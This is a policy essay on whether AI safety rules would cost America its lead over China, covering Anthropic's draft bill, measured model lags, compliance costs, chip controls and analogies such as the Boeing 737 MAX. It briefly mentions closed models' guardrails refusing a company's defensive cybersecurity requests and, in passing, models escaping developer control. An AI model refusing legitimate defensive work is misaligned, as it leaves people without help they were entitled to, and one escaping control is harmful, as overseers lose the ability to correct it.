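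Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and it avoids asking officials to judge models they may not understand. It works less well for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that kills millions, and no court could award damages if there were no survivors to claim them. It also doesn't solve the collective action problem, in which a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Sacks and Bessent are right that each company could slow down by itself, but the executives were complaining about the consequences of doing so alone.

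In October Bessent said he wanted "safe acceleration". Asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) also reports that he planned to propose a channel for the two governments to warn each other of AI accidents. He thought Beijing had begun to see the danger in its own freely available models, which he described as 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but without guardrails. The administration's reviews were still voluntary, though he said the administration reserved the right to intervene if a company pressed ahead despite safety concerns.

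### Does Washington act as if it were in a race?

Officials who oppose a safety rule because they fear China's progress should also be reluctant to speed that progress up. But in December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats such decisions as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as though it were in a race.

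Sacks thinks that America wins if the world runs on American technology, and that Chinese developers are less likely to build their own chips if they can buy Nvidia's. That is a coherent commercial strategy, but it weakens the case against safety testing. If winning means selling hardware and software over many years, delaying a model by a month or two for testing is unlikely to decide the outcome. The strongest argument against such a delay assumes a short race to a decisive breakthrough, and some of the administration's advisers don't believe such a breakthrough is near.

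The Commerce Department tightened the policy in November with a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centers abroad. Leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding more chip controls to the annual defense bill.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to regular assessments by independent evaluators. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department (Business Today, *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*).

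To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and states would lose the power to set their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

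Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't act against smaller harms. However, the bill's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion resemble figures in SB 53, and a law on catastrophic risk needs some threshold. The word "imminent" is the more serious limit. SB 53 uses its figures to help define the risks that companies must plan for, long before any disaster is near, whereas Anthropic's draft would use them to determine when a judge could act. A model that made it much easier to develop a biological weapon over the next two years might not count as an imminent risk, even if everyone agreed that it was dangerous.

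Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in the House in July, and found that Anthropic's version would override more state law and give the government weaker enforcement powers. He thought the company was trying to use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to remove important state laws in exchange for some transparency. The draft also seemed to contradict Anthropic's position in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

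Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on officials' power to write detailed rules, but thought it was better on evaluators' access to information. He also suggested that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse the government's powers, which is a reason to limit them that has nothing to do with China. Anthropic had grounds for that worry because the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February, four months before the company had to suspend its models.

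Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply to critics from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and that some members of Congress won't vote for AI legislation unless it also restrains regulation. He wrote that federal law should override state rules on AI safety only narrowly, and in return for a stronger national standard. He promised to revise the draft so that states could still set standards for evaluators and require companies to be able to shut their models down. Mowshowitz considered the promised changes an improvement but still found the draft unacceptable, because it was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as its condition for overriding state law.

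Neither side in this exchange relied much on arguments about China. They disagreed about which level of government should regulate AI, how far to trust the president, and whether Anthropic was protecting the public or itself.

The suspicion that safety laws favor large firms was also part of that argument. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's wider plan because a few leading companies from one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. That is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules, especially in private, but a weaker objection to existing state laws, which place the heaviest duties on the biggest developers. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not apply to a start-up whose models stayed below that level.

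### Congress after the midterms

In November 2026, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. The original would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in the same three areas as Anthropic's draft. The revision would make federal law a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. According to Politico, it would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

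Some Republicans support legislation. Cruz had argued that America should out-innovate China and not burden its own developers, but he worked with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. In the House, members of both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. They want to curb the technology's dangers without giving up American leadership, so they will face the same trade-off whenever a safeguard slows development.

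## How close are the rivals, and how much ground would safety rules cost?

Legislators who want to reduce AI's dangers without losing America's lead need to know how large that lead is and how much a given safeguard would shrink it. Published estimates of the lead range from almost nothing to ten months, mostly because researchers measure it in different ways. Estimates of how much safety rules would shrink it vary even more, because one person may have in mind a required yearly report and another a pause lasting years.

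### Nearly level, or half a year behind?

The gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. The main evidence comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7%.

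That percentage means little because, as with chess ratings, only the difference between two Arena scores matters. Under the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The lead was again 39 points in the week of November 16, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the weekly ranking.

Voters may also be poor judges of the abilities that matter here. In that November ranking, Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had the same score as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released nine months later. If voters can't tell those two models apart, they could easily miss a nine-month Chinese lag. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that models may rank high partly because they are adapted to Arena.

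Other researchers measure how long ago an American model first reached a Chinese model's current score. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of the index for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones. The AI writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scores old and new models on one fixed scale. Most of these comparisons cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best of those are Chinese.

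| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Open and closed models on hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on secret tests | 8–10 months |
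| Raschka | Best open model and closed models, December 2026 | 3 months |

Public tests overstate the ability of a lagging model if its developer trained it on the questions or on similar ones, which may be why the lag is so much longer on secret tests. Raschka's method tends to produce a short lag because he looks for the first public closed model that matched or beat the open model's score. Closed models improve in jumps, so a smoothly improving frontier would have passed that score earlier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes this problem and prefers to fit smooth curves.

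The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because this kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

A developer can be far behind its rivals even when its model scores only slightly lower on a test. DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's, which Bloomberg Intelligence called a gap of only 3% (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). When leading models already get most of a test right, a much better model can score only a little higher.

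Changing the tests can have the opposite effect. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the browser maker Mozilla, using data up to September 1, found the best open model three points behind the leader on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. By the time Tom's Hardware published *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the leading Chinese model trailed 47 points to 65. Artificial Analysis had revised the index in the meantime, and American companies had released stronger models.

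Together, these measures suggest that the best public Chinese models trail by about four to seven months, and by more on unfamiliar tasks. A rival that close could conceivably take the lead. Stanford HAI writes that the two countries have swapped first place several times since early 2025, but Epoch AI has not recorded a Chinese model at the frontier since 2023.

These comparisons cover only released models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Companies racing to automate AI research would use their internal models, so the gap between those models matters most, and it could be larger or smaller than the public one.

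### What the rules would cost in time

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, starting with testing. He estimates that METR spends $5 million a year and that Apollo Research, another nonprofit that evaluates models, spends $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company because it would pay higher salaries. He expects a future flagship model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as training.

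People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested that the total would be 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for rules that campaigners may seek next, such as outside audits and chip location tracking.

He estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. A 2% burden would cut the advantage to about 9.8 times. If every doubling of the advantage adds the same number of months to the lead, the time lost is one to two years multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the advantage shrinks. The table applies this formula to his figures and to some heavier burdens.

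| Change | Factor by which the advantage shrinks | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 1.02 | 3–6 days |
| Rules add 10% | 1.1 | 2–4 weeks |
| Safety work takes a quarter of computing power | 1.33 | 6–13 weeks |
| Ten rules each add 10% | 2.6 | 5–10 months |
| Chip sales cut the advantage from tenfold to double | 5 | 8–17 months |

Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten burdens of that size might change the outcome of a close race. The table supports this, since five to ten months is about as long as the measured lead. That lead is shorter than one to two years, perhaps because Chinese developers copy American advances quickly. The times in the table may therefore all be too long, though their proportions would stay the same.

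These are an outsider's guesses, informed by conversations with insiders rather than by company accounts. Testing also takes a larger share of the budget on cheaper projects, since $25 million is 2.5% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. However, California's heavier duties apply only to large developers.

A more serious objection is that Alexander's 2% estimate covers laws that demand little, since companies can rewrite the frameworks they have to follow. Rules strict enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low could slow companies far more. Karnofsky, for example, worried that securing Anthropic's models against state-backed thieves might have required a pause of years. Alexander's estimate is a good answer to people who say that existing state laws will let China win, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of stricter rules.

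Abiri argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, because clear duties reduce uncertainty and investors prefer regulated markets. Much of the supporting research comes from environmental law. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which Abiri cites, found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This finding is reassuring about ordinary compliance costs, but a carmaker that loses three months to an emissions rule can catch up later. People who fear that a rival will make a decisive breakthrough in AI think a developer might not get that chance.

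### Delay and lost usefulness

How far a delay sets a developer back depends on when in the process it happens. If the government examines a finished model for 30 days before release, the developer loses a month of sales and its public lead shrinks by a month. But it can keep working on the next model during the review, so the loss doesn't grow with each new model.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor could slow development itself. With two such waits a year, a developer could lose up to four to six months, roughly the whole measured lead over China. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers can use older models in the meantime. But the loss from this kind of rule could still be far more than 2%, and it would grow as AI did more of the research.

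Safeguards can also make a model less useful to honest customers. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was under cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their guardrails blocked the requests. It turned instead to GLM, an open Chinese model without those restrictions, according to an analysis by research firm RedMonk in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

RedMonk also cites an estimate that Chinese models accounted for 63% of companies' usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in July 2026, up from 4.5% in early 2025. Safeguards probably explain little of that rise, because Chinese models are also much cheaper. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost about a third as much as Claude Fable 5.

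Alexander thinks China's best chance is in applications, such as using AI in factories and drones, where rules on users matter more than rules on developers. His example is Colorado's original 2024 law, which required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. Such a requirement might lead a small business to avoid AI altogether, whereas a large developer can afford a fixed testing bill. On this view, someone worried about Chinese competition should object to laws like Colorado's before tests for biological weapons.

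### What Moonshot gave up

The competitive threat argument also assumes that the rival won't sacrifice similar performance for safety. Moonshot is a partial counterexample. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model still led all open-weight models on Raschka's scale in December.

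This gave limited protection. The previous model scored only 33%, so the new one is far better at hacking even after the cut. Anyone with the weights can also train the missing skills back in, although that takes more work than getting around a filter.

Other Chinese developers may not follow Moonshot. In October 2026, researchers found that GLM 5.3, from Moonshot's competitor Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). The Moonshot case disproves the claim that Chinese developers will accept no restraint, but they may still accept too little.

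Chinese law restrains developers in other ways. Abiri explains that the 2023 rules on generative AI require them to file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". The government dropped the draft's blanket licensing and its unrealistic demand that all output be true and accurate. Reuters judged the final version "far less onerous" than the draft.

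The duties that Abiri lists don't include testing whether models can help with weapons or escape human control, so they may do little to reduce catastrophic risk. But they still take time and money, and a month spent on political censorship slows a developer as much as a month spent on safety. A fair comparison would count the whole burden on both American and Chinese developers, which officials who cite China seldom try to do.

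### Chips and secrets

If the aim is to stay ahead, chip controls probably matter much more than lighter safety rules. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power America and China would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about two. By the conversion above, America would lose about 80 times as much time from a drop from ten to two as from a 2% safety burden.

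Chinese developers are already short of chips. Zhipu, which makes GLM, has reportedly postponed releases since Washington tightened its rules on renting chips abroad. Tom's Hardware estimates that these rules, together with better defenses against copying, could widen the gap to about nine months, from three to six. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centers.

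Other evidence suggests the gap is narrowing. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about a year. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its data end before the latest chip rules. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence also credits Chinese researchers with getting more out of the hardware they have, which would weaken the effect of the chip controls.

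Some opponents of chip controls say chip scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. Alexander replies that, by the same logic, these opponents should welcome strict safety rules as a way to toughen American companies. He also sees no good evidence that Chinese models make better use of computing power.

A developer can also lose its lead when rivals copy its model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stealing a model's weights would be worse, because the thief would get the finished model at once.

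This makes security different from most other safeguards. It slows a developer down, but it also keeps rivals from taking what the developer has built, so a company that weakens its security to move faster may shorten its own lead. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models, and that chip tracking done for safety would also expose smugglers. An official who fears China therefore has a reason to demand more security than companies would choose for themselves.

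### How long a lead would last

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that countries that give up regulation for speed get neither a lasting lead nor more security, and that each country's sprint for advantage leaves all of them more vulnerable. As evidence that leads don't last, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. However, a small gap in scores can still mean a lead of several months.

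The history of particular inventions is more convincing. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of its models that reasoned at length before answering. Arbel and Tokson point out that although OpenAI kept its methods secret, the release proved the approach could work. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

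Arbel and Tokson conclude that the race with China is misdescribed. Countries keep adding to their military AI abilities, with no finish line like the Moon in the space race. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. They want anyone who has any of these in mind to say so openly. They also doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which aren't connected to networks.

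In some industries, leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which depend on factories, capital and practical know-how that outsiders can't easily copy. AI software spreads more easily, but the chips that run it spread slowly. Arbel and Tokson's argument is therefore stronger against racing to release models than against protecting a hardware lead.

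Abiri argues that weaker rules make countries less secure. In the near term, they leave countries exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, they let knowledge of biological weapons spread beyond a few state laboratories. In the long run, they encourage developers to deploy systems that nobody can control. A country that loosens its rules to get ahead of its rival therefore increases dangers that could come from its own companies.

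Rapid diffusion also weakens the case for regulating models at home. If a Chinese developer releases an equally dangerous open model six months later, an American rule will have delayed the danger by only about six months. Rules that target something other than the models may protect people for longer. One of Abiri's examples is screening synthetic DNA orders, which can stop a would-be attacker regardless of which country's model gave the advice.

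### When a few months could be decisive

A small lead would matter much more if AI sped up AI research. Suppose a follower stays six months behind a leader on the same path. If progress became ten times as fast, those six months would contain five years of progress at today's rate. The leader might then have abilities that the follower couldn't understand or defend against. METR has already found some acceleration, with Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before.

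A speed-up in AI progress would also make delays matter more. At ten times the pace, a 90-day wait would mean losing progress that used to take about two and a half years. Someone who expects such a speed-up can accept Alexander's estimate for existing laws and still resist a long delay at the critical moment.

Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually show diminishing returns and that hardware and electricity would limit the acceleration. They think a rival would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. But that may be too late if the leader can do something irreversible first. Their better answer is that the technology itself is dangerous. Nobody yet knows how to align a system far more capable than people, so a country that cuts precautions to build one first might lose control of it before it could use the advantage.

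A lead can also protect people without the leader trying to dominate anyone. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and withheld their methods. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #197* that discoveries like this could be terrifying if American closed models didn't have a large lead.

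Defenders already have only a short head start on hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Such a lead helps only if the leader is careful with what it finds. The cryptography case therefore supports staying ahead but gives little reason to relax security or testing to do so.

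Concern about losing ground is harder to dismiss for a long pause than for a test. A year is longer than every average lag measured so far, so if American developers stopped for that long while Chinese ones kept their pace, China would probably take the lead. Chinese developers might slow down somewhat without American models to learn from, and American companies would keep their data centers and could restart with more computing power, but neither effect is certain enough to rely on. Alexander doesn't defend a pause by America alone, and notes that most people who want a pause want China to join it.

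Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, so he wants to widen that lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian doubts that a wider lead would make the US comfortable slowing down. People in Washington told her that America should get further ahead so that it would have room to slow down, but none of those she asked could clearly say how far ahead would be enough.

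Qian thinks much of the anxiety comes from Chinese strengths that would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that electricity into comparable computing power. Fears about scientists returning to China also seem exaggerated, since 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Unless officials say how large a lead would be enough, they can use a lead of any size to argue against slowing down, either because it is too narrow or because it is too valuable to risk.

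## What happened when other regulated industries loosened standards to keep up with rivals?

In the cases of the Boeing 737 MAX and British banking before 2008, fear of losing business to a rival helped to weaken the protection that existing rules and regulators gave. Governments can also misjudge how far ahead a rival is. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, when it actually had very few. That case is a less close parallel to AI regulation, since no safety standard was at stake.

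### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. According to a CIA essay, American intelligence agencies judged that December that the Soviet missile program had "an extremely high priority" and might even be a crash effort. A later estimate projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961.

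The agencies had little direct evidence until satellite photographs, intercepted communications and spies provided it in late 1961. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (September 1961), available in the State Department's archive, they described their evidence as firmer than ever and now put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

British analysts had earlier come closer to the truth about these missiles using much the same raw intelligence, because they started from different assumptions. In its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA accepted that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it. It blamed the impression that Soviet successes had made on analysts, politicians and the public.

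President Eisenhower's administration sped up its missile programs and arranged to station missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey without waiting for better evidence. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, although the CIA's director had briefed him that July on the differing estimates, according to Military Wiki. In February 1961, Kennedy's defense secretary said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort. Kennedy still asked Congress for more missiles the next month, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

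Officials acted partly from fear of a gap and partly because they wanted weapons that could survive a surprise attack. Correcting the estimate did not reverse their decisions. Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, came years before the date the CIA had thought most likely.

### Boeing's answer to Airbus

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, whose new engines promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, and the head of its commercial division told staff in January that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737. Then the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, phoned Boeing to say he was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. By August 2011, Boeing had announced the re-engined 737 that became the MAX. One industry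 analyst estimated that it would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could cause a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

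Boeing told airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required it to pay $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots couldn't fly both versions interchangeably. The committee's staff calculated that a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million as a result.

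Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, and this affected both the design and what the company told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. In 2013, managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led to simulator training. The same year, staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing already knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a result the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.

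The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA, and no rule required it to. At least four of the Boeing employees who knew about it were authorized to check the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

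On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, bringing the number of passengers and crew killed to 346.

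### How the protection fell

Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft had met the regulations. Aviation's strict numerical limit on catastrophic failures had stayed in force. But Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, so it did not get the closest scrutiny. A strict limit protects passengers poorly if the manufacturer can decide, with little challenge, which systems need the most careful checks.

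American aviation regulators have relied on private individuals for some inspections since the 1920s. The FAA says this frees its limited staff for the most important and novel problems. Elias (2021) writes in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for Congress, that the FAA office that mainly oversees Boeing's commercial aircraft had about 40 employees. Boeing's representatives worked for the company they were checking. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

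Competition with Airbus only partly explains the crashes. Airbus also put new engines on an old design, but had no comparable crashes. Investigators found problems with Lion Air's maintenance records, and several Boeing employees traced the company's decline to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report. Still, the internal emails provide an unusually clear link between the promise of cheap training and specific safety decisions.

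Airbus was regulated too. The FAA and its European counterpart generally accept each other's approvals, so the two companies faced similar demands. Boeing's protections weakened anyway, which suggests that regulating both competitors isn't enough if nobody independent checks their work.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. The act banned undue pressure on employees who do certification work for the FAA, required large manufacturers to adopt formal safety management systems, and authorized $27 million a year for three years to hire more experts. It also barred the FAA from giving staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. As Elias notes, Congress repealed provisions from 2018 that had directed the FAA to reduce delays and make full use of delegation. Congress had passed them only weeks before the first crash.

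According to Flying, the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, told the House that he had "reset the relationship with Boeing". Boeing gave MCAS a second sensor and recommended the simulator training it had spent years avoiding. The FAA kept delegating work to Boeing but supervised it more closely. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, and the FAA then limited Boeing's production of the aircraft. Nobody died, but the accident showed that Boeing's safety problems had outlasted the reforms.

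The concession was also a bad business decision. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the crashes would cost it nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times what it could have owed Southwest. The prospect of such a loss should have made the company careful, but its managers had been confident that the aircraft was safe.

### Light-touch banking

Before 2008, London and New York competed to host the world's banks. A British law of 2000 required the Financial Services Authority, the country's financial regulator, to consider Britain's competitive position. In January 2007, New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer released a report warning that the city could lose its lead to London, partly because of American regulation. Opponents of heavier regulation in either city could therefore cite competition from the other.

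Lord Turner became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, during the financial crisis. The following February, he told members of Parliament that the agency's approach had, in retrospect, been wrong. Supervisors hadn't considered it their job to question banks' strategies. He said politicians had instead asked them "why are you being so heavy and intrusive" (Corporate Law and Governance, 2009). The article *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation* called these remarks deeply embarrassing for the prime minister, Gordon Brown. Turner had an interest in spreading the blame beyond his agency, but he wasn't defending his own record.

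The British government rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland with about £45 billion. In its 2011 report on the bank's failure, the Financial Services Authority, which had supervised the bank, attributed its weak supervision partly to political demands for light-touch regulation and for attention to London's competitive position.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) saw light-touch supervision as only one cause of the financial crisis. According to *Turner report published*, its official review also blamed imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation of little social value, and serious flaws in the rules on how much capital and ready cash banks must hold. The review traced these problems to an exaggerated faith that markets would correct themselves. The review itself, *The Turner Review* (2009), set out a "more intrusive and more systemic" approach to supervision.

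The capital rules followed an international agreement, so many of London's rivals had similar weaknesses. Common rules remove the disadvantage of acting alone, but they can still leave every country that follows them with too little protection.

Parliament dropped the reference to Britain's competitive position when it replaced the Financial Services Authority after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2023, it gave the two successor agencies a new duty to promote the economy's international competitiveness and growth. The duty is secondary, so the agencies must pursue it only as far as it fits with their main objectives, which include keeping banks sound. Supporters argue that a regulator should notice when a costly rule adds little protection.

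That is reasonable, and the ranking gives officials grounds to refuse a dangerous concession, but it helps less if they don't see the danger. In 2006, the FSA didn't think it was trading stability for business, because its supervisors believed that banks understood their own risks, and political pressure gave them little reason to check.

### When competition raised standards

In *Trading up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described what he called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, as federal law allowed, and carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling in such a large market. Once they had paid for the technology, they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere, and some could gain from them. German manufacturers that sold many cars in California, for example, supported stricter European limits that their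 French and Italian competitors would find harder to meet.

The effect also seems to cross borders. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that exported cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. This is a correlation, but a simple race to the bottom would produce the opposite.

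Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied what industries in American states spent to reduce pollution from 1977 to 1994. They concluded that California had at best a minor influence on other states' policies.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of rules. A car has to meet California's limit to be sold there, no matter where it was built. But a rule on a factory's own pollution applies only where the factory is, so the owner can threaten to move. A steel mill in Ohio, for example, can sell to Californians without following California's rules for steel mills.

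### The cost of slow drug approval

A strict standard can also kill people. Drug regulators have faced this objection for decades, and their history includes good evidence on both sides.

In 1960, an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain. Frances Kelsey, the agency's reviewer, kept asking for better safety evidence despite repeated pressure from the company. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. If Kelsey had treated foreign approval as a reason to hurry, many more American children would have been harmed.

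In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. By the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell had documented a "drug lag", in which British patients received many useful medicines years before Americans did. Officials have a strong incentive to approve drugs slowly, because the public can identify the victims of a bad drug but usually not the people who die waiting for a good one.

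In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved up to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of no more than 56,000 years. These figures depend on how they valued the drugs, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

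Also in 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have safety problems later. Hiring reviewers lets an agency do the same work sooner, but a deadline can also lead it to do less of the work, particularly if the staff don't grow with the number of applications.

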